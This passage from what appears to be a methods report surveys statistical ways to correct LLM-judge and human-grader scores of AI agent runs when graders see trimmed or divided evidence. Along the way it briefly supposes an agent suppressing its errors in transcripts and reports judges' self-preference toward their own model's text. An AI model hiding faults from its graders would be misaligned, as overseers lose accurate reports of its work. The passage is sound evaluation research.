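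Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two, before trusting a shared correction. This check detects the problem in the biology case but doesn't catch every failure. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Trimming transcripts is likely to make J differ between agents, because the judge's sensitivity depends on how many of each agent's faults the trimming hides.

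### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can also skip the error rates and measure the average gap between the two verdicts directly. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's flag rate on the runs without re-grades, then subtracts the amount by which the judge over-flagged in the re-graded sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the other runs − (judge's rate on re-graded runs − full-view rate on re-graded runs)

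If the judge flags 30% of the other 800 runs and 60 of the 200 re-graded runs (30%), and the full-view graders fail 50 of those 200 (25%), the estimate is 30% − (30% − 25%) = 25%. The formula does not divide by J, so a poor judge does not make the estimate unstable. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the full-view failure rate in the re-graded sample and adds only a fraction, λ, of the difference between the judge's two flag rates, with λ chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. When J is zero, λ is also zero, and the estimate is the failure rate among the re-grades.

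Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect. They also proved that no standard method does better than a well-tuned PPI++ for pass/fail verdicts. For the example above, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80, their formulas give the following margins.

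| Method | 95% margin around an estimate of 25% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±16.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.6 points |
| The 200 re-grades alone | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points |

Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. The third, PPI++, does slightly better, but it makes the 800 other scores worth only about 26 extra re-grades. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would make them worth about 254. Evaluators can use this comparison to decide whether to include partial-view scores in the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a method for planning how many human labels an evaluator needs to reach a given precision.

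Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes. They treated people's choices as the truth and used a random 10% of them as the re-graded sample. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. But the sample held only 41 to 49 votes per comparison, and the textbook formula applied to those votes alone would have given intervals roughly 24 to 26 points wide. The LLM judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seem to have added very little.

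In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right where the shared correction had failed. But with Mistral Large as the judge, it put Gemma 15 points ahead instead of 4.8, and its interval missed the true value. PPI++ also needs re-graded outputs from every system, so it avoids much less re-grading than a reusable correction is meant to.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the re-graded runs are a random sample of all the runs. Lee and colleagues showed that its estimates become biased when the true rate in the re-graded sample differs from the rate in the rest, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased if the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, is therefore the better choice when the evaluator can draw a fresh random sample from each system. The Rogan-Gladen correction is better suited to a fixed calibration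 set with an artificial share of faults, but only if there is good reason to think that the judge's error rates on that set also hold for the runs being scored.

### When the re-grades are not a simple random sample

A simple random sample is often inefficient, because the faults a judge misses are scattered among many correct passes. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model labelled job advertisements. The label applied to 13% of them and the model missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 would contain about 18 misses. An evaluator of agents would learn more from the same budget by re-grading long runs more often than short ones.

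Weights can correct for unequal chances of selection. In the earlier example, 700 short runs have a 10% fault rate and 300 long runs have a 40% fault rate, for an overall rate of 19%. Suppose the evaluator re-grades a random 70 of the short runs and 90 of the long ones, and finds 7 and 36 faults. The raw rate among the re-grades is 43 out of 160, or 27%. But each short run had a 10% chance of selection, so it stands for ten runs, while each long run had a 30% chance and stands for 3⅓. The weighted count is 70 + 120 = 190 faults in 1,000 runs, which is the correct 19%. If the evaluator had re-graded only short runs, weights could not have corrected the estimate, because the long runs would have had no chance of selection.

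Doubly robust estimation combines such weights with a model that predicts the full-view verdict from data recorded for every run, such as the judge's score, the length and the number of tool calls. The evaluator averages these predictions over all the runs, then adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the re-graded runs. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is sound if either the prediction model or the weights are good enough. When evaluators choose the re-graded runs themselves, they know each run's chance of selection exactly, so the weights are right even if the prediction model is poor.

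*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to keep PPI++ intervals valid when items are chosen selectively for human labelling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to runs that arrive one at a time. The method decides at random whether to send each run to a person, and the interval remains valid even if the evaluator stops as soon as it is narrow enough.

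Selection probabilities are harder to handle when the evaluator has to estimate them. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) studied human raters who drop out or who differ from the population of interest. They varied the dropout, the mismatch and the quality of the LLM ratings in three datasets and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

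| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Recalibrated version of PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ failed almost completely because its assumption of random sampling was false. But the gap between the two doubly robust versions shows that doubly robust estimation isn't automatically safe when the weights are estimates. The evidence is also partly artificial, since only DICES, a set of conversations rated for harm, used real human ratings. The PRISM "human" ratings came from GPT-5.

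Double robustness brings no benefit when the old answers it reuses are too unlike the new ones for weighting to help, as in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). The paper compared five systems on 4,961 prompts, treating GPT-5's scores as the truth. Its simpler method estimated how a cheap judge's scores relate to GPT-5's and applied this to new answers from each system. This method ordered pairs of systems correctly 94.4% of the time, against 94.1% for a doubly robust version that also used weighted old answers.

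Landesberg and Narayan add a check that is well suited to cases where graders see different evidence. For each new system, the evaluator re-grades a small sample and tests whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator recalibrates for that system or declines to report an absolute score. In their experiment, a deliberately unhelpful system failed this test, while three others passed.

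All of these methods require the re-graded runs to resemble the others after adjusting for what is on record. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with house prices in which this condition failed because expensive houses were up to ten times as likely to have a label. Every method tested gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. An evaluator's estimates could be biased in the same way if the transcripts available for re-grading are the ones in which the agent didn't suppress its errors.

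### Models of grader severity

Educational testing has its own tools for unequal graders. Item response theory is a family of models that infer an unobserved quality, such as writing skill, from scores on several tasks. The many-facet Rasch model extends it with a term for each rater's severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as:

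log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the log-odds that output n gets score k rather than the next score down. θ_n is the output's quality, δ_i the difficulty of the criterion, ρ_j the severity of rater j, and τ_jk that rater's threshold for score k. The raters' assignments must overlap, directly or through shared material. If each rater scored a separate set of outputs, a harsh rater with good outputs would look the same as a mild rater with bad ones.

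Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to summaries of news articles that 15 people had rated for OpenAI. In the raw averages, T5 did best among the AI systems. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries, partly because severe raters had scored at least one of those two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They couldn't estimate a joint model that included the systems as a factor, so they fitted each system separately, and the new ranking depends on those separate scales being comparable.

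LLM judges also differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their average scores spanned 219 points, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error on other essays only from 191 points to 160, so most of the error did not come from constant severity. On two of four English essay sets, the judges were harsher towards better essays, and on a third the pattern reversed. All the judges had read the whole essay, so a single severity term was not enough even when they had equal evidence.

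A severity model fits missing evidence even less well, because missing evidence affects only some of a grader's runs. Suppose a judge grades the same 700 short and 300 long runs and catches every fault it can see, but sees only half of the faults in the long runs. It correctly flags 10% of the short runs, but flags only 20% of the long ones, where the true rate is 40%. A severity model treats this judge as slightly lenient on every run. Shifting its log-odds by a constant until the total reaches the true 19% gives fault rates of about 15% for short runs and 28% for long ones, so the short-run rate is now wrong too. The shift would also be the wrong size for any system with a different share of long runs.

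Giving the judge a second severity term for trimmed runs would correct the averages, but the evaluator can estimate it only by re-grading trimmed runs with the full view. Without those re-grades, the evaluator can't distinguish a hidden fault from a good run, and missing flags will look like higher quality. Even with them, the term would lower the scores of clean and faulty trimmed runs alike. More generally, these models may not carry over well from people to machines. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the human-testing conditions for which the standard methods were developed.

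### Worst-case bounds

When the full evidence no longer exists, the evaluator can't re-grade the affected runs and may have no good reason to assume that they resemble the others. The economist Charles Manski argued that researchers in this position should report the whole range of answers consistent with the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are unreadable, and graders saw the other 900 in full and failed 180. If every unreadable run was a success, the failure rate is 180 / 1,000, or 18%. If every one was a failure, it is 280 / 1,000, or 28%. An evaluator who reports 20%, the rate among the readable runs, is assuming that the unreadable ones failed equally often.

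*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies similar reasoning to settings where a human decision-maker, such as a judge in court, determines which outcomes researchers observe. Because that person may know things that aren't in the data, the paper derives ranges. It gives single estimates only if it assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded facts and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

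The range from 18% to 28% settles some comparisons. A second system that failed 300 of 1,000 fully readable runs has the higher failure rate in this set, whatever the first system's unreadable runs contained. If it had failed 250, either system could have the higher rate. Generalising beyond these runs would also require accounting for sampling error.

The width of the range equals the share of unreadable runs, so recovering evidence narrows it, while collecting more runs with the same defect doesn't. If the evaluator finds backup logs for 60 of the 100 unreadable runs and 24 of those runs failed, the range shrinks to between 20.4% and 24.4%. If the 60 are also a random sample of the 100, the evaluator can estimate that 40 of the 100 failed, which gives an overall failure rate of 22%.

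## The case for giving graders less evidence on purpose

Some evaluators deliberately remove evidence because much of a transcript has no bearing on the criterion, whereas those who discard or adjust scores treat missing evidence as a defect. To decide whether the agent in the kettle run followed the refund policy, a grader needs the policy, any order lookups with their results, and the refund itself. Including the greeting and the product page makes grading more expensive and may distract the grader. Evaluators who remove such material argue that a shortened transcript is complete enough to grade if it contains everything the criterion depends on.

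### Sharper screenshots or more of them

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this on phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). Their dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs in which four AI agents operated Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run as a success or failure, with access to every screenshot, every action and the agent's reasoning. The researchers then varied how many screenshots an LLM judge received while keeping the cost roughly constant, so a judge with more screenshots got blurrier ones.

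| Maximum number of screenshots | Resolution | Accuracy with GPT-5-mini | Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Original | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

GPT-5-mini was 4.6 points more accurate with 16 sharper screenshots than with 192 blurred ones, a difference of about 43 runs. The resolution changed along with the number of screenshots, so this doesn't show that the extra screenshots confused the judge. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judges in the last two rows saw the same screens for nearly every run, and the four-point drop between those rows comes almost entirely from the blurring. Going from 16 to 48 screenshots added screens for the longer runs, but accuracy changed by only 0.6 points, or about six runs.

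In another of the team's tests, which kept the resolution fixed, GPT-5-mini reached 89.6% with up to eight screenshots and 90.8% with up to 48, so extra screenshots helped slightly when they didn't reduce sharpness. These results suggest that an evenly spaced sample loses little on this task, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget should make sure the judge can read the screenshots it gets.

Cutting the evidence further was riskier. One existing method shows the judge only the last screenshot and a text description of the elements on it. With GPT-5-mini, it was right 76.4% of the time and recognised only 62% of the successful runs, while the judge given up to 48 screenshots recognised 95%. The prompts also differed, so the difference in evidence may not be the only cause. Judges can also rely too heavily on the final screen when they have earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found 48 runs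 that at least four of five existing methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini, and in 12 of them this led the judges to miss earlier evidence that the agent had finished the task.

How much evidence a judge needs also depends on the criterion. Success at a phone task often shows on several screens, but a forbidden tap may show on only one. A judge that gets 16 evenly spaced screenshots from a 48-screenshot run will miss any particular screen about two times in three.

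### When extra evidence gets in the way

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of irrelevant evidence from the effect of length. The judge always saw the screenshot that decided the verdict, along with either other screenshots from the same run or noise images that used the same number of tokens. Only the other screenshots lowered the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of successes it recognises with the share of its passes that are right. The harm in this test therefore came from plausible screens that competed with the decisive one, not from length alone.

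Their own system first writes a text timeline of the run, then looks at screenshots one at a time if the timeline leaves a question open. With the same small base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored an F1 of 71.3, against 66.7 for a method that reads many screenshots at once. But it was also more lenient. It recognised 96% of the successful runs, against 62% for the other method, but only 57% of the runs it passed had actually succeeded, against 72%. An evaluator who is looking for faults might reasonably prefer the many-screenshot method despite its lower F1.

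Some judges can also choose their own evidence. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that received a full computer-use run, with up to 300 screenshots, with judges that used tools to open the screenshots they wanted. People recorded pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions within each pair to produce coherent runs that did the wrong thing. In one, the user wanted a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed a pentagon. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct runs and its accuracy on incorrect runs.

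| Judge model, harder test set | Full run | Judge picks its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.5 judged considerably better when it chose its own evidence, but two of the open-weight models judged worse. These results don't isolate the effect of seeing less evidence, because a judge with tools also works through more steps before deciding. Letting the judge choose can also make the evidence unequal in a new way, since it may open 40 screenshots from one run and five from the next. Evaluators who compare systems this way should at least record what the judge opened.

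Text judges have similar trouble with evidence they are given. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses based on supplied documents. The judge must pick the better response by applying four criteria in order: whether answering or refusing was correct, then faithfulness to the document, completeness and conciseness. A verdict counts only if the judge picks the right response in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

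The judges also sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations from six of the judges, and accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when they counted only correct verdicts that used the right criterion. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, but a gap that large suggests a judge can have the document in its prompt and still not use it properly.

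Accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench also generally fell as the documents grew longer. Some of that decline may come from the type of task, because the summarisation documents tended to be longer than the question-answering ones. Newer judges may also be less affected by length. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% accuracy on paired responses to long inputs, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. A small judge, Kev-4B, started at 78%, lost about 20 points by 8,000 tokens and fell to 44% at 64,000, although only nine test items were that long. An evaluator who trimmed transcripts to suit a small judge may have no reason to keep trimming them for a larger one.

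Length has less consistent effects when the work under review is itself long. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested four strong judges on six datasets of long outputs, such as research reports and stories. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three datasets. In a fourth it was highest for moderately short outputs, and in the other two, creative writing and medical reviews, it showed no clear decline. Where accuracy does fall, an evaluator can't fix the problem by cutting the output, because the judge would no longer be grading the same work.

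In the same study, supplying the reference answer raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 82% when they had to decide whether a long solution had reached the correct final answer. Adding a rubric to the medical reviews lowered their accuracy. For monitors that watch an agent step by step, *StepShield* (2026) reports slightly better results with the five preceding steps than with the whole history.

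### How much of a conversation a rater needs

Human raters don't always do better with more context. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, hired crowd workers to rate responses from 40 conversations about film recommendations. Three workers rated each response for relevance (whether a recommended film fitted the user's request), and three rated it for usefulness to the user. The researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation the workers saw. Workers who rated usefulness also saw the user's next message, which often contained a reaction.

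In a second phase, the researchers replaced the earlier conversation with something shorter: the user's first request verbatim, a summary by GPT-4, or GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted. The table shows the agreement between workers in each condition.

| What workers saw of the earlier conversation | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
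| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as graders saw more context, while agreement on usefulness peaked when they saw part of the conversation and then fell. For usefulness, the first request alone did at least as well as the whole conversation and took far less reading. The first request was probably enough because users in this dataset tended to keep the same preference throughout. It would mislead a grader if a customer opened by asking for a refund and later agreed to a replacement. When graders saw GPT-4's version of the user's request instead of the original, agreement on relevance was no better than with no context.

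Workers with no context also gave more positive ratings. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers lacked the evidence to mark a response down, which is also why a reply-only judge passes the kettle run. Relevance labels from workers with no context and workers with full context matched for 61% of responses, but usefulness labels matched for only 15%. Usefulness had three possible ratings, so labels drawn evenly at random would have matched about a third of the time. Workers within each group agreed with each other reasonably well, but pooling the two groups' labels would have mixed two quite different sets of ratings.

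These figures can't show which amount of context gave the most accurate ratings, because the researchers had no ratings from the users themselves. They warn that workers who saw only the first request may sometimes have agreed on the wrong label. Agreement on usefulness may even have fallen because workers had better evidence. In some conversations, the system recommended a film that had already come up, and the user then said they would watch it. Workers who saw the whole conversation could see the repetition and had to decide whether it made the response less useful. A clearer rubric might have settled that question without hiding any of the conversation from them.

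### Grading a random part

An evaluator can also save effort by asking for fewer judgments while keeping the evidence intact. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human annotators, who checked summaries of stories and biomedical articles clause by clause against the source. Scores recalculated from a random half of each summary's clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical), but the spread between annotators grew by 30–40%.

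Almost all of the annotators said that they still had to read the whole source before judging, and highlighting the passages that seemed relevant didn't make them more accurate (92% with highlights, 93% without). *LongEval* therefore supports asking graders for only a sample of the judgments, but it doesn't support trimming what they read.

Partial scores are usable because the graded clauses are chosen at random. Suppose one clause in a 20-clause summary is false, so 95% of the clauses are accurate. A random half includes the false clause half the time, which gives a score of 90%, and otherwise gives 100%. The average is still 95%. But if the criterion is that the summary contains no false statements, the same procedure passes this faulty summary half the time. Compliance checks on agents, such as the one in the kettle run, usually apply this kind of all-or-nothing criterion. Krishna and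 colleagues acknowledge that partial scoring may miss problems when errors are rare.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rankings of LLM judges remain stable under "partial observability", meaning that some of the judges' results are missing. Each item in the benchmark is a pair of conversations, one with a planted flaw. A judge reads both in full and has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the results, the ranking of 21 judges stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation above 0.95. These results were missing completely at random, the most harmless case in Rubin's classification. An evaluator can conclude that grading a random subset of items is often safe, but not that it is safe to cut text out of each item.

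### What blinding should hide

Some facts are worth hiding from a grader even when they would fit in its context. Blinding withholds information that could sway the verdict but doesn't help show whether the run meets the criterion, such as the name of the tested system. Suppose two systems behave identically, and in 20 of every 100 runs the grader can't tell whether the agent made a required check. If the grader passes those runs only for the system with the better reputation, the two scores will differ by 20 points.

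The evaluator wants to find out which system behaves better, and a score can't be independent evidence of that if the grader uses a system's reputation to fill gaps in the evidence. Knowing the system's name might still make individual verdicts more accurate on average, since a system with a good record is more likely to have made the check.

Seeing other graders' scores causes a similar problem. Siro and colleagues cite earlier work on dialogue evaluation in which people who saw an anchor value gave ratings close to it. A second grader who knows the first score no longer gives an independent opinion, even if the first score was right. Siro and colleagues also hid the purpose of their study from the workers in case it affected the ratings. Blinding also helps when graders disagree. Wan and colleagues had people re-check, under blind conditions, 71 runs where an LLM judge and a rule-based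 check had disagreed, and the people sided with the LLM judge more often.

Whether to hide a fact from a judge depends on the criterion it is grading. *AgentVidBench* (2026) scores how well agents gather evidence when they answer questions about videos, and its judge never sees the answer key, so the researchers can check whether higher-scoring runs reach the right answer more often. If the judge saw the key, it could reward correct answers directly, which would make the check circular. But a judge grading correctness needs the key, as the jump from 55% to 82% with a reference answer shows.

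Whether a judge should count an agent's reasoning as evidence also depends on the criterion. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests whether agents base their answers on what appeared on the screen. Its judge first lists what the screenshots show, without deciding whether the task succeeded or comparing the list with the agent's answer. The agent's thoughts don't count as evidence unless the same information is visible on screen, so the judge can't accept a confident explanation as proof of something the agent never saw. That rule would make no sense for a criterion about whether the agent planned to mislead the user, because the agent's reasoning may be the best evidence of such a plan.

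Removing the author's name doesn't always stop a judge from being influenced by who wrote the text. In *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges when it had written the test conversations, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had. The same change moved Opus 4.7 from 11th to third and barely affected the order of the other 19 judges. Tang and colleagues attribute this to self-preference. Something in the text gave the judges an advantage that removing a name wouldn't eliminate, since both conversations in a pair had the same author and the judges couldn't simply favour their own work over a rival's. It is safer to avoid a judge that shares a model with the system under test.

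Evaluators can't hide the order of two responses, but they can have each pair graded in both orders. In the creative-writing test by Chen, Dong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 79% of pairs when the order changed, compared with 11% for Kimi-K2.6. Averaging the results from both orders prevents either position from having an advantage, but it can't establish a sound preference when the verdicts contradict each other.

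### A chosen view and a length limit

A view chosen for a criterion and a transcript cut to a length limit may be the same length but differ in which judgments they can support. A chosen view is sufficient if any two runs that look the same in it deserve the same verdict, which rules out view-blind faults. A very small view may be enough for some faults. Mohammadi found no measurable benefit from showing the judge the agent's steps as well as its reply when the fault had changed the reply.

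To check the refund policy, the evaluator might show the grader only the policy, every order lookup with its result, and the refund. That is enough only if the agent had no other way to learn the delivery date. If the customer had uploaded a delivery receipt that the policy accepts as proof, the grader wouldn't see it and might fail an agent that had followed the rules. The evaluator has to know where relevant evidence can appear, which is easier when the agent works at a scripted support desk than when it has access to the whole web.

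Evaluators can also easily misjudge what a grader uses. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) removed a transcript from its judge's input because the rubric never referred to it. Agreement with human grading on 93 answers fell from 94% to 90%, a difference of three or four verdicts that may be chance. The comparison required a hand-graded sample, which any evaluator who plans to give a grader less evidence can also produce.

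A length limit removes text whether or not the criterion depends on it. The scoring pipeline in *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, cuts off any output after 6,000 characters to stop degenerate outputs from distorting the scores. That may be sensible for short factual answers, but it would remove the conclusion from a long answer that ends with one. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt exceeded their context window and the researchers had to truncate it. The longest prompts may also have been the hardest, but accuracy fell less for models with larger windows, as one would expect if the lost text was part of the cause.

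A length limit also lets the grader see all of a short run but only part of a long one, while a rule such as "show every order lookup and every refund" selects the same kinds of steps from both. Evenly spaced screenshots fall in between, because the rule is the same for all runs, but 16 screenshots cover every step of a short run and only a third of the steps in a 48-step run.

A view that hides some faults can still be better than the full record if the judge discriminates well enough on the faults it can see. Suppose irrelevant steps distract a judge, so its paired discrimination is 0.60 with the full transcript but 0.80 on the faults visible in a narrower view. The narrower view is then better as long as it hides less than 25% of the faults, since 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

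The share of faults that a narrow view hides depends on the agent as well as the view. If the view hides 10% of one agent's faults and 50% of another's, the judge's discrimination is 0.72 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The second agent will look safer than it is, even though the view was a good choice on average and the evaluator applied it consistently. Before comparing agents on a narrow view, the evaluator needs to re-grade a sample of each agent's runs with the full evidence, and repeat this whenever an agent changes.

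## The case for combining graders who saw different evidence

When evaluators combine graders, no single grader needs to see all the evidence, as long as the graders together see everything the criterion depends on. One grader might read the tool calls, another the screenshots and a third the final reply, and each could catch faults that the others couldn't see. The rule for merging their verdicts determines how many of those faults affect the final score. The usual rule, a majority vote, suits graders who all saw the same evidence, but it works very badly when each saw a different part.

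### Three graders with a third of the run each

Suppose an evaluator divides a long run into three parts and gives each part to a different grader. The run contains one fault, which shows in only one part. Each grader has a 0.9 probability of flagging a fault it can see and a 0.05 probability of flagging a part without a fault.

Under a majority vote, the panel flags the run if at least two graders do. Only one grader can see the fault, so the panel normally catches it only when another grader happens to raise a false alarm too:

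0.9 × (1 − 0.95²) + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.088

The second term covers the rare case where the grader whose evidence contains the fault misses it and both of the others raise false alarms. The any-flag rule, under which one flag is enough, misses the fault only if none of the three graders flags the run. It catches 1 − 0.1 × 0.95² = 91% of such faults, but it also flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of clean runs.

| What each grader reads | Rule | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
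|---|---|---|---|
| A different third | Majority | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| A different third | Any flag | 91% | 14% |
| The whole run | Majority | 97% | 0.7% |
| The whole run | Any flag | 99.9% | 14% |

The last two rows assume that the graders are as accurate on the whole run as on a part of it and that their errors are independent. The any-flag figures for divided evidence barely depend on independence. Whatever the other two graders do, the panel catches at least the 90% of faults that the grader who sees the relevant part flags, and the false-alarm rate can't exceed 3 × 5% = 15%.

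An evaluator can also average the graders' scores. Averaging three pass/fail verdicts preserves the number of flags, so the result depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. Averaging scores out of 10 loses more information, because two 9s and a 3 average 7, as do three 7s. For these scores, taking the lowest is the closest equivalent of the any-flag rule. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that a plain average can be badly biased when some judges malfunction, and proposes a robust average that limits their influence. When graders see different evidence, the robust average could discount a low score from the only grader who saw the fault.

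The any-flag rule flags more clean runs as the number of parts grows, reaching 40% with ten parts and the same graders. To keep the panel's false-alarm rate at 5%, each grader's rate would have to fall to 1.7% with three parts and 0.5% with ten, and stricter graders usually miss more faults. An easier solution may be to have someone read the whole run whenever a grader flags a part. If 20% of runs are faulty, the three-part panel would send about 30% of runs for this second reading.

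None of these rules detects the skipped date check in the kettle run, for the same reason that it is hard to spot in Inspect Scout's segments. To detect it, the graders would have to report facts instead of verdicts. Each could list any refund or date lookup in its part, with the step number, and a short program could flag the run if no lookup came before the refund. A single false report of a lookup before the refund could then hide the fault.

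### When every grader has the same evidence

The standard argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

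In the three-part example, two of the graders violate the accuracy assumption because they are wrong 95% of the time on a run whose fault they can't see. When all the graders see the same evidence, the independence assumption is usually the problem.

Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the votes of such jurors are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. If each juror could inspect the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate clue, their votes might be independent given the defendant's guilt or innocence. But jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence, and it can mislead all of them, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. So anyone who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to do the same.

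Dietrich and List prove that as a jury sharing the same evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, provided each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. Suppose graders share a view that points to the truth for 80% of runs, and each reads it correctly 90% of the time. One grader is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, where the second term covers graders who misread misleading evidence and are right by accident. A majority of three is right in 78% of cases, and no panel sharing this view can exceed 80%.

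Even a unanimous pass may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. If 200 of 1,000 runs contain a fault and the shared view hides half of those faults, a panel that reads the view perfectly will flag 100 runs and pass 900. However many graders agree, 100 of those 900 runs, or 11%, will be faulty. Dietrich and List make the same point about convictions, writing that if the evidence can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, neither can a unanimous jury of ten million. *Jury theorems*, a later chapter on this literature, concludes that the supposed infallibility of large groups fails in almost all real applications.

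The model also gives evaluators a reason to divide the evidence among graders or add to it. Adding graders to the same view reduces errors in reading it, but finding what the view leaves out requires new evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to fact-checking, where judges without reference material can all miss the same false claim. It estimates when a panel's agreement is untrustworthy and sends risky accepted claims to be checked against evidence.

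### The same votes can mean different things

We can't tell from a panel's verdicts alone how the evidence was divided among the graders. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so both give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they watched the same flip, the best combined estimate is still 2/3, but if they watched different flips, the odds double again to 4 to 1 and the best estimate is 4/5. Averaging the two forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases.

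The same happens with flags. Suppose 20% of runs contain a fault, and the three graders from the earlier example again make independent errors. The table shows the probability that a run is faulty, given how many graders flagged it.

| Number of flags | Each grader read a different third | Each grader read the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.9% |

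When only one of three graders flags a run, the flag has a 60% chance of being right if the graders read different parts, but a 5% chance if they all read the whole run. An evaluator can't tell which case applies from the votes alone, so a panel's results need to include a record of what each grader saw.

Satopää and colleagues extend the idea to partial overlap with a model in which each forecaster sees some share of a common pool of information. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, each uses 30% of the pool, and both forecast 70%. By their formula, the best combined forecast is 70% if they used the same information, 77% if half of it overlapped, and 92% if none did. As overlap falls, the best rule becomes less like averaging and more like adding up votes.

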